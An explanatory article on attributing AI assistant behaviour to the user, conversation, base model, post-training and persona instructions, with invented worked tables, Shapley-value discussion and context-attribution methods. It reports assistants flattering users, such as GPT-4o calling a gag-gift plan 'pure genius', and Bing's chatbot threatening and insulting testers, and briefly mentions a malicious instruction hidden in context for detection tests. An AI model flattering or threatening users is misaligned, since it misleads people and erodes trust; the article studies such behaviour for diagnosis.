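# Attributing an AI assistant's behaviour to the user, the base model, post-training and persona design

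## What produces an assistant's reply

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a neural network that predicts how a text will go on, with further training that makes it answer questions and follow instructions in the manner of one fairly constant character. Assistants sometimes do things that nobody asked for. They flatter, they threaten, they slide into mysticism over a long conversation, or they bring up goblins in answers about software. Attribution means finding out where such a behaviour came from, and there are five sources to consider:

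- the user, whose wording steers the assistant whether or not they mean it to;
- the conversation so far, including the assistant's own earlier replies;
- the base model, which is the network after its first and longest training, on large amounts of text, and before anyone trains it to act as an assistant;
- post-training, which covers all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant;
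- the persona instructions, a text in which the developer, or a company building on the developer's model, describes the persona: the traits, values and manner the assistant should present.

Suppose a user pastes in a plan to sell ice cubes by post, and the assistant calls it brilliant even though the postage costs more than the ice and the ice would melt on the way. Each of the five sources could have helped to produce the word "brilliant", and each has its effect at a different stage.

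### Pretraining: a model with many voices

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token given the tokens so far, and repeating this step produces a whole passage. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it computes) until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text.

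Few companies publish the details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of one model family, along with its data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a stage on long documents.

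A base model continues text and has no default personality, according to *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article on chatbot personas in the newsletter Understanding AI. It imitates whoever seems to be writing. The writer gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, 143 words of a colleague's article, and the model named the colleague, although the article was newer than the model. The same ability to continue text makes base models awkward to use. A base model asked for the capital of France may respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since quiz questions tend to come in lists. Researchers got around this by putting the label "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. The most likely continuation is then an answer, after which the model goes on to invent the user's next question.

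For the ice-cube plan, the base model's contribution might simply be familiarity with enthusiastic writing. The web has plenty of product launches and supportive forum threads where people praise new ventures.

The Olmo team included instruction data and worked reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining mix to prepare the model for later stages. A habit that already shows in the base model could therefore come from text that somebody selected with an assistant in mind, rather than from raw internet text.

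### Post-training: one voice by default

OpenAI describes a two-step training procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training updates the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each signal counts relative to the others shapes the final behaviour.

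Some of those signals rest on human preferences. Understanding AI recounts that OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank alternative responses for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and used the rankings in reinforcement learning. For preference training, the Olmo team used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward signal. It then added reinforcement learning on general chat and on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Lambert notes that preference training works on whole completions, so it can affect the tone and shape of a reply.

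Ettinger and colleagues report that base training took about 47 days for the larger Olmo model and post-training about nine. These durations don't measure how much each stage influences the model's replies, because the nine days include repeated runs with different settings, and a short stage aimed at the assistant's manner can change it a great deal.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher, Michala and colleagues, 2026) calls the result of all this the "AI Assistant", one character the model learns to play out of the many it could. It is still an open question whether post-training selects a character already learned in pretraining, as researchers at Anthropic suggest, or creates a new one.

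User feedback is an obvious possible cause of the praise for the ice-cube plan. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and later wrote that such feedback can favour agreeable responses. According to the newsletter Interconnects, flattery probably also results when developers collect preferences by having the person who wrote the prompt judge the answers. Someone who has just written a business plan, for example, is badly placed to mark down a response that praises it.

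### Persona design as a training target

Developers design the assistant's character and apply that design both during training and at run time.

Persona design in training usually starts from a written description. In *Lecture 13* of the same course, Lambert distinguishes two uses of such a document. Anthropic's 2022 constitution was a list of principles used during training, which the model applied to criticise and revise its own outputs and to generate preference data. OpenAI's Model Spec describes the behaviour that training should produce. The lecture also quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic on "character training", in which the model invents queries relevant to a chosen trait, writes several responses, and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. The rankings are then used as training data, without human labels.

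A developer can also reward a style directly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company did this for "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. OpenAI rewarded the nerdy style during training and also instructed the model to use it whenever a user selected the option. Attributing a behaviour to the Nerdy persona could therefore mean that the reward caused it or that the instructions did.

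A published description of character is good evidence of what the developer wanted but weaker evidence of what caused a given reply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why. Training may lag behind the document or inadvertently teach something that contradicts it. No training process covers every situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new setting. For example, OpenAI's model flattered users even though the Model Spec explicitly discourages flattery.

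### The text the model receives

Once training is over, the weights stay fixed until the developer ships an update. Two replies from the same model differ only because of differences in the input or chance.

That text is a single sequence. Hugging Face stresses in *Chat templates* that even in a chat, the model just continues a series of tokens. Software called a chat template joins the messages and inserts markers that show who is speaking. Two assistants built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and each performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

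The system prompt, a block of instructions that the user normally never sees, comes first in the sequence. OpenAI's guide to the format of its open gpt-oss models divides this material into two messages. The system message opens with the fixed line "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", followed by dates and technical settings. A separate developer message holds what most people mean by "system prompt". The format has five roles, listed here from highest to lowest priority when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant and tool.

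Persona design enters for the second time here. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* advises developers to set tone and level of detail in these instructions. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, reproduces a line from the system prompt of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that told it to adapt to the user's tone and preference over the conversation. Persona instructions can also let an assistant object to how the user speaks to it. Willison also records a line that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4.5's prompt in November 2025, which allowed the assistant to insist on kindness from a user who insults it.

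In an example from the Hugging Face guide, a system message instructs the model to reply in the style of a pirate. The user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the model replies in pirate speech that helicopters are not food. The instruction prompted the dialect but contained no pirate speech, so the model could only comply because it had learned some in training. If either the instruction or that training had been missing, the model would not have used the dialect, which hints at why contributions may not add up to fixed shares.

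Consumer products add still more to the sequence. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions, which apply to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also curated memories automatically from past chats, according to OpenAI. Custom instructions belong with the user, who wrote them. Memories fit best with the conversation, although software may have chosen what to keep. These additions can also work against the persona. OpenAI warns that a saved preference for serious answers may override a personality the user picked from the menu. An outsider who tests the bare model through a programming interface does so without any of these additions.

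The user with the ice-cube plan may have written that they had finally figured it out and were quitting their job. Perhaps they spent twenty earlier turns on names and logos, and the assistant's warm replies about each are now part of the text it has to continue. A gradual shift of this kind over a conversation is called drift. A stored memory might record that the user likes encouragement. If the system prompt also asks the assistant to match the user's tone, an excited user is likely to get an excited answer.

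### Activations

Between the text and the reply lies the network's computation. At each of its layers the network turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activations, and these numbers carry whatever the model has worked out about the text so far. Researchers have found that many traits correspond roughly to a direction in this space of numbers. The recipe in Lambert's lecture goes as follows. Write prompts that elicit a trait, such as flattery, and matching prompts that suppress it. Record the activations at one layer under both, average each set, and subtract:

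v = (mean activations with the trait) − (mean activations without it)

The result, v, is an activation direction. Projecting new activations onto v measures how strongly the trait is present. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers can add a multiple of v to the activations h while the model writes, so that h becomes h + αv. If it does, flattery should increase when α is positive and fade when α is negative. A high reading on a flattery direction just before the word "brilliant" would indicate the network's state, but the user's excitement, the system prompt or the training could each have produced that state.

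### Chance, and why one screenshot is weak evidence

The network's final output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities, and software then usually draws one token at random in proportion to them. If the model gives "brilliant" a probability of 0.2, "ambitious" 0.3 and "risky" 0.1 after the words "Your plan is", submitting the same text again can easily produce a different verdict. The chosen word is added to the text the model continues from, so "brilliant" will tend to be followed by reasons for calling the plan brilliant.

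A single reply shows that a behaviour is possible and very little else, since the rate could be 2 per cent or 90 per cent. To estimate the rate, one has to submit the same text many times and count how often the behaviour occurs. If 40 replies out of 200 call the plan brilliant, the estimated rate is 20 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 3 percentage points. That estimate applies only to this plan in this conversation. A behavioural pattern is something an assistant does at a measurable rate over a stated set of situations, such as a hundred poor business plans from users in different moods.

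Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT‑5.1. This was visible only in counts across many answers. No single answer would have revealed a problem, since one "little goblin" could, as OpenAI writes, be harmless or even charming.

Screenshots have two further defects. First, people post strange replies and not dull ones, so even if only one conversation in a thousand produced a strange reply, a million conversations would supply a thousand screenshots. Second, a screenshot leaves out most of the text the model received. ChatGPT can list personal context that contributed to a reply, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor, and shared links omit the memory sources.

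In April 2025, in a real case similar to the ice-cube plan, GPT-4o praised a plan to sell excrement as a gag gift. Willison quotes the reply, which called one of the proposed products "pure genius". Interconnects points out that OpenAI had changed both the weights and the system prompt around that time. A reader who has only the quoted reply cannot tell which change mattered, or whether a second try would have produced a plainer answer.

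## What it means to say that one source caused a behaviour

To find out how much the new system prompt contributed to GPT-4o's praise for the gag-gift plan, someone would have to run the same weights and user message many times with the old and new prompts and compare the rates of praise. Any claim that a source caused a behaviour depends on a comparison like this, even when it is unstated.

### Potential outcomes

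Statisticians call the two sides of such a comparison potential outcomes. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, apply the idea to the stages of AI training. Y(1) is the outcome if a stage happened, Y(0) is the outcome if it did not, and the causal effect is the difference:

τ = Y(1) − Y(0)

The definition also applies to prompts and conversations, with Y as the rate of a behaviour over many replies. The effect of a source is the rate with the original source minus the rate with that source replaced and everything else fixed. If an assistant flatters in 75 per cent of replies under its persona instructions and in 30 per cent when other instructions replace them, the persona instructions have an effect of 45 percentage points in that setting.

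A patient can't both take a drug and not take it, so one of the two outcomes always stays hypothetical. Assistants are easier to study because researchers can run the same weights on two versions of a prompt a thousand times each. Changing a training stage is far more expensive, since it takes a second training run or, as Zhang and colleagues propose, an estimate of what that run would have produced.

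Keeping "all else fixed" also requires choosing how to treat later events that the source itself affects. Suppose a user opens with a boast and the assistant answers warmly for twenty turns. A researcher who replaces the boast but keeps the twenty warm replies measures only the boast's direct effect. If the assistant writes those replies afresh, the result also includes the boast's effect through them. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) deals with the same problem in stroke research, where a change of diet can affect the risk directly and also through blood pressure. For training, Zhang and colleagues skip a stage and then run the later steps as usual. The recipe for those steps stays fixed, but they start from different weights and so have different results.

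It may be impossible to split the total effect into direct and indirect parts. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's example of a drug that activates a protein and then attacks the disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the drug works. A boast and the warm replies that follow it could combine in the same way.

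### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Three sources can each be present or replaced: T, a training reward for agreeable replies; P, persona instructions to match the user's tone; and U, pressure from a user who says they have already quit their job. A researcher tests all eight combinations on the same set of poor business plans and counts the flattering replies.

| Sources present | Flattering replies |
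|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| T | 10% |
| P | 5% |
| U | 10% |
| T and P | 25% |
| T and U | 30% |
| P and U | 15% |
| T, P and U | 75% |

The rate is 5 per cent with none of the three sources present and 75 per cent with all three, a rise of 70 points. Removing the user's pressure when all three are present lowers the rate from 75 to 25 per cent, a drop equal to 71 per cent of the rise. Adding the same pressure when none are present raises the rate from 5 to 10 per cent, which is only 7 per cent of the rise. Both calculations of the user's share are correct. They give different results because the effect of user pressure depends on what else is present: it adds 5 points with nothing else, 10 with the persona instructions, 20 with the training reward and 50 with both.

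Some notation helps to keep these comparisons apart. Let Y(S) be the rate when the sources in the set S are present. Adding source i to that set has the effect

Δ(i, S) = Y(S with i) − Y(S)

The main effect of a source is the plain average of Δ(i, S) over every combination of the other sources. With n sources there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such combinations, so

M(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ Δ(i, S)

For user pressure this gives (5 + 10 + 20 + 50) / 4 = 21.25 points.

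An interaction is the part of an effect that appears only when two or more sources are present together. For a pair,

I(i, j) = Y(i, j) − Y(i) − Y(j) + Y(none)

The training reward and the persona instructions have an interaction of 25 − 10 − 5 + 5 = 15 points. The interaction between the reward and user pressure is also 15 points, and the one between the instructions and user pressure is 5. Subtracting the three separate effects and the three pair interactions from the total rise of 70 points leaves a three-way interaction of 25. Sources acting alone therefore account for 10 points, pairs for 35 and all three together for 25, so 60 of the 70 points depend on combining at least two sources.

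Interactions are also harder to measure than single differences. With 200 replies per row of the table, the drop from removing the training reward has a standard error of about 4 points. The three-way interaction has a standard error of about 7 points because it is calculated from all eight rates, each with its own sampling error.

Whether two sources interact can depend on how their effects are compared. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, notes that risks can be compared by subtraction or division. Suppose the reward and user pressure together produced flattery in 20 per cent of replies instead of 30. They would still have an interaction of 5 percentage points by subtraction, but none by division, since each source doubles the rate and the two together quadruple it. The guide adds that neither scale indicates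 a particular mechanism.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is a source's average added effect over all orders of adding the sources. Three sources have six possible orders. User pressure comes first in two of them and adds 5 points each time, and it comes last in two and adds 50. In the remaining two it follows the reward alone, adding 20, or the instructions alone, adding 10. The average is 140 / 6, or 23.3 points. The general formula weights each combination by how many orders lead to it:

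φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × Δ(i, S)

Here |S| is the number of sources already present. All four measures, in percentage points, come out as follows.

| Source | Added to the empty case | Main effect | Shapley value | Removed from the full case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: training reward | 5 | 26.25 | 28.3 | 60 |
| P: persona instructions | 0 | 16.25 | 18.3 | 45 |
| U: user pressure | 5 | 21.25 | 23.3 | 50 |
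| Sum | 10 | 63.75 | 70 | 155 |

A company that looks only at its own logs could attribute 100 per cent of the variation in flattery between calm and excited users to the user, because every conversation in the product has the same weights and persona instructions. Yet removing the training reward, which never varies in the logs, would lower the flattery rate for excited users by more than removing their excitement would. The claim "most of it was the user" therefore cannot be judged until the speaker names the comparison, because it is false at 7 per cent or the Shapley share of 33 per cent and true at 71 or 100 per cent.

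The geneticist Lewontin made this argument about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), first published in 1974. If two men lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, he wrote, it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and bricks. He thought researchers should study what geneticists call the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The eight-row table of flattery rates is the same kind of table, and we can compute the shares from it, but we can't recover the eight rates from the shares.

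### Replaced with what?

Each of these effects also depends on what replaced the source. An empty system prompt, an obvious replacement for persona instructions, is itself a condition the model may have been trained on. A model trained on many conversations without a system prompt may have learned a default manner for that case. If every training conversation opened with a fixed line, an empty prompt is unfamiliar and the model's replies may be odd for that reason. A researcher could instead restore the previous version of the prompt to measure the effect of the update, or delete a single sentence about tone to measure the effect of that sentence.

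There is no neutral user either. Even someone who describes a business plan in a flat tone gives the model clues about what sort of answer would suit them. Suppose that, with the training reward and the persona instructions in place, the assistant flatters a calm user 25 per cent of the time and a user who asks for harsh criticism 8 per cent of the time. User pressure then raises the flattery rate by 50 percentage points compared with the calm user and 67 compared with the critic. Averaging over real users does not solve this problem. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) notes that an average prediction may correspond to no case that could occur. If half of a product's users gush and the other half are hostile, the average user resembles none of them.

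Researchers who explain the predictions of simpler models have the same difficulty. For tabular data, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that a neutral reference point rarely exists and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), which covers a popular method for computing Shapley values, describes estimates from a single baseline as perhaps the easiest to understand but leaves open which baseline to use.

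Shares measured against different baselines don't add up to the combined share, even when the causes don't interact. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives the example of a population in which 20 per cent of people have one exposure, 30 per cent have another, and nobody has both. The standard formula attributes 16.7 per cent of cancers to one exposure and 37.5 per cent to the other, a total of 54.2 per cent, but only 44.5 per cent to the two together. The totals differ because the calculation for each exposure assumes that everyone without it is at background risk, although some of those people have the other exposure.

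Some replacements create inputs unlike anything in training. If a developer rewarded a style only in conversations that contained matching persona instructions, deleting those instructions tests the model where the style was not rewarded. This can show whether the style has spread, but it is weak evidence about how the style works when the instructions are present. Kumar and colleagues describe an extreme case in which researchers built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial combinations that a Shapley method uses. As a result, the method's explanation made the models look fair.

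### When either source would have been enough

A behaviour is overdetermined when two sources are present and either alone would have produced it. Suppose the persona instructions tell the assistant to encourage people, a saved memory records that this user likes encouragement, and either is enough to produce flattery. The table below compares this case with one in which flattery requires both. The rates are again invented.

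| | Neither | Instructions only | Memory only | Both | Drop from removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 5% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 35 points |
| Both are necessary | 5% | 5% | 5% | 75% | 70 points | 35 points |

When either the instructions or the memory is enough to cause the behaviour, a developer who deletes only the instructions sees no change and may conclude that they were harmless. A developer who deletes only the memory may make the same mistake about the memory. Only a test that removes both, or that starts with neither and adds each one separately, shows that either is enough. Shapley values do not help here, because they are the same as when both sources are needed, a case in which deleting either one stops the behaviour completely.

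Epidemiologists have two models of causation. According to *Unraveling Causality*, the counterfactual model starts from a cause and describes its effects, while the sufficient-cause model starts from an effect and describes its causes. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome. One person may be at risk from several of these sets at once, and changing a single exposure and comparing the outcomes will not show how many.

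*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a related distinction, from Sander Greenland and James Robins, between excess cases and etiologic cases. Excess cases would not have occurred without the exposure. Etiologic cases are those in which the exposure played a part in producing the disease, including some that would have occurred anyway. When instructions and memory are each enough to produce flattery, the instructions produce no excess flattery, but they may have played a part in every flattering reply. The number of replies attributed to the persona therefore depends on which definition is used.

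When people explain an outcome, they also tend to prefer causes that were necessary for it. Kumar and colleagues discuss a beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, they expect people to name the temperature as the explanation, because the long wings require it but don't require either mutation in particular. They think this preference conflicts with any method that divides the outcome among the temperature and the two mutations.

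### The case for Shapley shares and the case against

Percentages from simple removal tests can add up to more than 100. In the worked example, removing the training reward eliminates 60 of the 75 points, so 80 per cent of the flattery is attributable to the reward in the sense epidemiologists use. By the same calculation, 60 per cent is attributable to the persona instructions and 67 per cent to user pressure, for a total of 207 per cent. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that totals for diseases can also pass 100 per cent. The 80 per cent for the training reward therefore doesn't leave only 20 per cent for everything else. Some reports on breast cancer made this mistake, according to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, when they took a figure of about 25 per cent for the major risk factors to imply that 75 per cent of the disease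 is not understood.

One remedy is to remove the sources one after another. Removing user pressure first, then the persona instructions, then the reward gives drops of 50, 15 and 5 points. Removing the reward first, then the instructions, then user pressure gives drops of 60, 5 and 5. Ferguson and colleagues show that such drops sum to the same total in any order, but that each factor's drop depends on when it is removed. Averaging each source's drop over all orders removes that dependence and yields a Shapley-type share. The number of orders grows quickly, from 6 for three sources to 120 for five, and for long lists of risk factors Ferguson and colleagues suggest sampling at least 1,000 orders at random.

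This average also has a mathematical justification. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) explains that it is the only method with four properties. The shares sum to the total, a source that never changes anything gets zero, and interchangeable sources get equal shares. The fourth property is additivity, which means that if one measures flattery about business plans and flattery about poems, each source's share of the two rates combined equals the sum of its separate shares. Kumar and colleagues consider additivity the most questionable of these requirements, because adding two games often means little. Adding rates of behaviour is at least easy to interpret. Someone who must divide a fixed amount of credit or investigation time among teams, without favouring any order, has a good reason to use Shapley shares.

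Shapley values are harder to interpret as causal effects. The reward's Shapley value is 28.3 points, but its effect is 5, 20, 20 or 60 points in the four possible settings, and no single change to the system lowers flattery by 28.3 points. Kumar and colleagues make this objection in general terms, arguing that each added effect is meaningful but that it is not clear that their average is. They also show that the Shapley value divides interactions evenly. For a model that multiplies independent inputs centred on zero, every input gets the same share, even if one is much larger than the rest. The 25-point three-way interaction in the worked example is likewise split into 8.3 points for each source, although no measurement supports that division over any other.

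The shares also depend on which sources count as separate players. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate this with a duplicated variable, and the flattery example has the same weakness. Counting the training reward and the persona instructions as one source, "the developer", raises the user's share from 23.3 to 27.5 points and lowers the developer's combined share from 46.7 to 42.5, although the assistant's behaviour is the same. The scale of measurement matters as well. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that explaining log-odds or a yes/no decision instead of a probability can change the sign of a share and which feature is most important. In the flattery example, switching to log-odds keeps the ranking but lowers the persona instructions' share from 26 to 22 per cent.

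Shares estimated from logs can also be wrong when the sources are correlated. If excited users tend to choose an enthusiastic persona, a method that relies on correlations can attribute to the persona an effect that the users' excitement caused. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model to predict the course of diabetes from ten features, and it used only three of them. A version of the Shapley value based on correlations in the data still gave the other seven a share of the credit. An experiment that holds the other sources fixed avoids this error, but it has to test some unnatural combinations.

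*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank a less important feature above a more important one. In functions of yes/no variables, a feature that appears in none of the minimal rules behind a prediction can have a larger Shapley value than one that does. The paper did not test assistants, but its result is a good reason to publish the full table of rates next to any shares.

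### Origin, trigger and remedy

People who ask what caused a behaviour may want to know why it exists, why it appeared in this conversation, or what would remove it. In the flattery example, the origin might be the training reward, which made agreeable replies more likely in general. The trigger would be the user's announcement that they had quit their job. The quickest remedy might be to edit the persona instructions. This takes an afternoon and lowers the rate of flattery by 45 points, even though the instructions have no effect on their own and have the smallest Shapley value.

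Philosophers distinguish a triggering cause, which sets off an event, from a structuring cause, which arranged things so that the trigger would have that result. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, uses these terms to clarify a dispute between Lewontin and the philosopher Neven Sesardic over whether heritability estimates trace genetic causes. She suggests that they hold different concepts of causation and discuss the matter for different purposes. A user who blames the training and a developer who blames the prompt could disagree for the same reasons, and each could be right about their own question.

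The source of a behaviour does not determine how it can be changed. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin stresses that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0 and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Otherwise, he writes, inborn errors of metabolism would be incurable. Adding one sentence to the system prompt may similarly remove a habit that comes entirely from post-training, even if the sentence replaces nothing that caused the habit.

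Removing a cause can also mean either that it was never present or that it was eliminated later. Ferguson and colleagues point out that "removing" a risk factor in their calculations refers to a population that never had it. Similarly, a model that never received the training reward differs from one that received it and was later trained against flattery. The 60-point drop in the table is for the model that never received the reward, and corrective training may not produce the same drop.

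Side effects are a separate question. Zhang and colleagues treat a high score for a training stage as a reason to inspect that stage, but they say that choosing a remedy requires a further look at the setting and at what else an intervention would change. For example, retraining without the reward might cut flattery by 60 points but also remove some of the patience with confused beginners that the same reward had taught.

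## Measuring what the user and the conversation contribute

To measure what the user or the conversation contributed to a reply, a researcher needs the complete text the model received and access to the same weights. The researcher then changes the user's words or the earlier turns and compares the replies.

### Rerunning a recorded conversation

Suppose the user with the ice-cube plan sends ten messages and sounds excited from the sixth onwards. The assistant answers the tenth by calling the plan brilliant. A researcher reruns the conversation in seven versions and collects 200 replies from each version. The results in this table are invented.

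| What the model receives | Replies that praise the plan |
|---|---|
| The full transcript up to the tenth message | 60% |
| The transcript cut after the fifth message | 10% |
| The transcript cut after the sixth message | 35% |
| The tenth message alone | 25% |
| The full transcript, with the sixth message reworded neutrally | 45% |
| The full transcript, answered by another company's model | 50% |
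| The user's ten messages, with the other model writing every reply | 15% |

Resampling the full transcript doesn't isolate any source, but it gives the rate that the other tests need for comparison.

Cutting the transcript after each user message shows when praise became likely. The rate rises by 25 points between the fifth message and the sixth, so the cause is in the text added between those cuts, which is the assistant's fifth reply and the user's sixth message. Submitting the tenth message alone removes the history but keeps the request. The rate then drops from 60 to 25 per cent, so the history contributed 35 points, given that last message.

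A neutral rewrite should keep the facts (the user has quit their job) and drop the excitement. Several wordings are worth trying, because any single one may change more than the tone. The 15-point drop here is only the direct effect of removing the excitement, since the later turns still contain the assistant's answers to the excited version.

Swapping the model separates the first assistant's current tendency to praise the plan from the effect of its earlier replies. Given the same conversation history, the other company's model praises the plan nearly as often, and the 10-point gap is only about two standard errors. When that model writes all its own replies, the rate falls to 15 per cent. The first assistant's earlier replies therefore seem to have caused much of the praise.

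The weakness of that last test is that the user wrote the ten messages in reply to a different assistant. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) met this problem in *Tokengeist* when they replayed recorded conversations about tasks such as changing a flight, with a new model writing every assistant turn. They kept a statement for analysis only if the whole chain of turns behind it survived the replay. With Llama-3.1-8B as the new model, 291 of 493 statements survived in one collection and 398 of 3,099 in the other. This criterion is strict, so the losses overstate how often any one user message stops making sense. *The Assistant Axis* replayed emotional and philosophical conversations through an altered version of the same model, and reusing the exact user messages did not dramatically disrupt the flow. It had less trouble probably because a message about loneliness can follow many more kinds of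 reply than a booking number can.

### Bing's chatbot and the cap on conversation length

Microsoft carried out a crude version of the truncation test in public. In February 2023 it gave early testers access to a Bing search chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Some testers soon published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them, and a New York Times columnist reported that it declared its love for him during a two-hour exchange. Microsoft blamed long conversations, writing that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke answers outside the intended tone. It added that the model sometimes mirrored the tone of the questions. On 17 February it capped conversations at five exchanges.

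If threats became rarer after conversations were capped at five exchanges, then length, or something users do only in long conversations, was helping to trigger them. The cap can't show what made the threats possible, because anything responsible in the base model, the post-training or the persona instructions was still there in a five-turn conversation. The cap was also a poor experiment. A shorter conversation contains fewer replies, so it has fewer chances to go wrong even if the risk per reply stays the same. The testers were changing too, since many had by then read the published transcripts and knew what to try. Resampling the published conversations at each turn, with the original weights and prompt, would have avoided both problems.

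### Finding the sentences that mattered

Cutting and rewriting work well when the researcher already suspects a particular message. For long transcripts, researchers can use an automated method called context attribution, which *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced to check which parts of a document led a model to a statement.

1. Split the context into d pieces, usually sentences.
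2. Delete a random selection of pieces. Write vᵢ = 1 if piece i stays and vᵢ = 0 if it goes.
3. Compute f(v), the probability that the model would produce the original reply from what is left. The model only scores the old reply and doesn't write a new one.
4. Convert this probability to log-odds, g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))], because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1 and a straight line can.
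5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then fit the regression g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.

The weight wᵢ is the score for piece i. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, but 32 random deletions were enough to estimate the scores because two sentences had nearly all the effect on the response and their effects were additive. Across three datasets and two models, 32 deletions matched or beat the simpler methods that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried. When they hid a malicious instruction in the context, it got the highest score more than 95 per cent of the time, though this is a fairly easy case because a single sentence changes the whole response.

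Flattery is harder to attribute because several sentences may each encourage it. Suppose the user says both "I've finally cracked it" and "this will change my life", and either is enough to give the word "brilliant" a probability of 20 per cent, against 2 per cent with neither. The difference in log-odds is 2.5. A regression without the penalty gives each sentence a weight of 1.25, even though deleting either one alone changes nothing. The weights would be the same if the probability rose to 20 per cent only when both sentences were present, and so would Shapley values, so only deleting each sentence individually distinguishes the two cases.

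The score also applies only to one exact wording. If a deletion makes the assistant write "inspired" instead of "brilliant", the method records a large effect even though the flattery is just as strong. Deleting a user's whole message can also leave two assistant turns in a row, which is rare in training data.

ContextCite needs fresh deletions for every reply. Its successor, AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) describe in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, does most of that work once. It uses attention weights, numbers inside the network that set how much each earlier token counts when the model computes the next one. The network has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some are much better guides to influence than others. AT2 learns a coefficient θ for each head from a set of examples with deletions, then scores a new piece of text as

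score(i) = Σ θₕ × (attention that head h pays to piece i)

where the sum runs over all heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that this performs about as well as running many deletions for each reply and costs several times less. The learning step matters, because a plain average over the heads had been nearly as good as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poor for Phi-3-mini.

Conversations create a further difficulty for both methods. In an airline example from Tang and colleagues, an assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. It had inferred this several turns earlier from the customer's health reason and a field in the booking record. Single-pass attribution gave the highest score to a turn that confirmed the cancellation and contained nothing about insurance eligibility. The original source gets little credit because the model has already incorporated it into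 one of its own replies, a problem Tang and colleagues call provenance collapse.

Tokengeist repeats the attribution backwards through the conversation. It finds the three earlier turns with the highest scores, attributes each assistant turn among them to the turns before it, and stops when it reaches a user message or a system prompt. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, this raised the average share of original sources found from 18 to 87 per cent. However, language models wrote the benchmark's answer key, and the conversations all involve tools and checkable facts such as dates and amounts. The procedure has not been tested on tracing a warm tone back through twenty turns.

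Stopping at user messages is also a choice. If the customer mentioned their health because the assistant asked for a reason, we could trace the cause back through the customer's message to the assistant's earlier question.

### Simulated users

A recorded user can't react to a changed reply, so researchers have a second language model play the user. They keep the assistant fixed and vary the simulated user's character or concerns.

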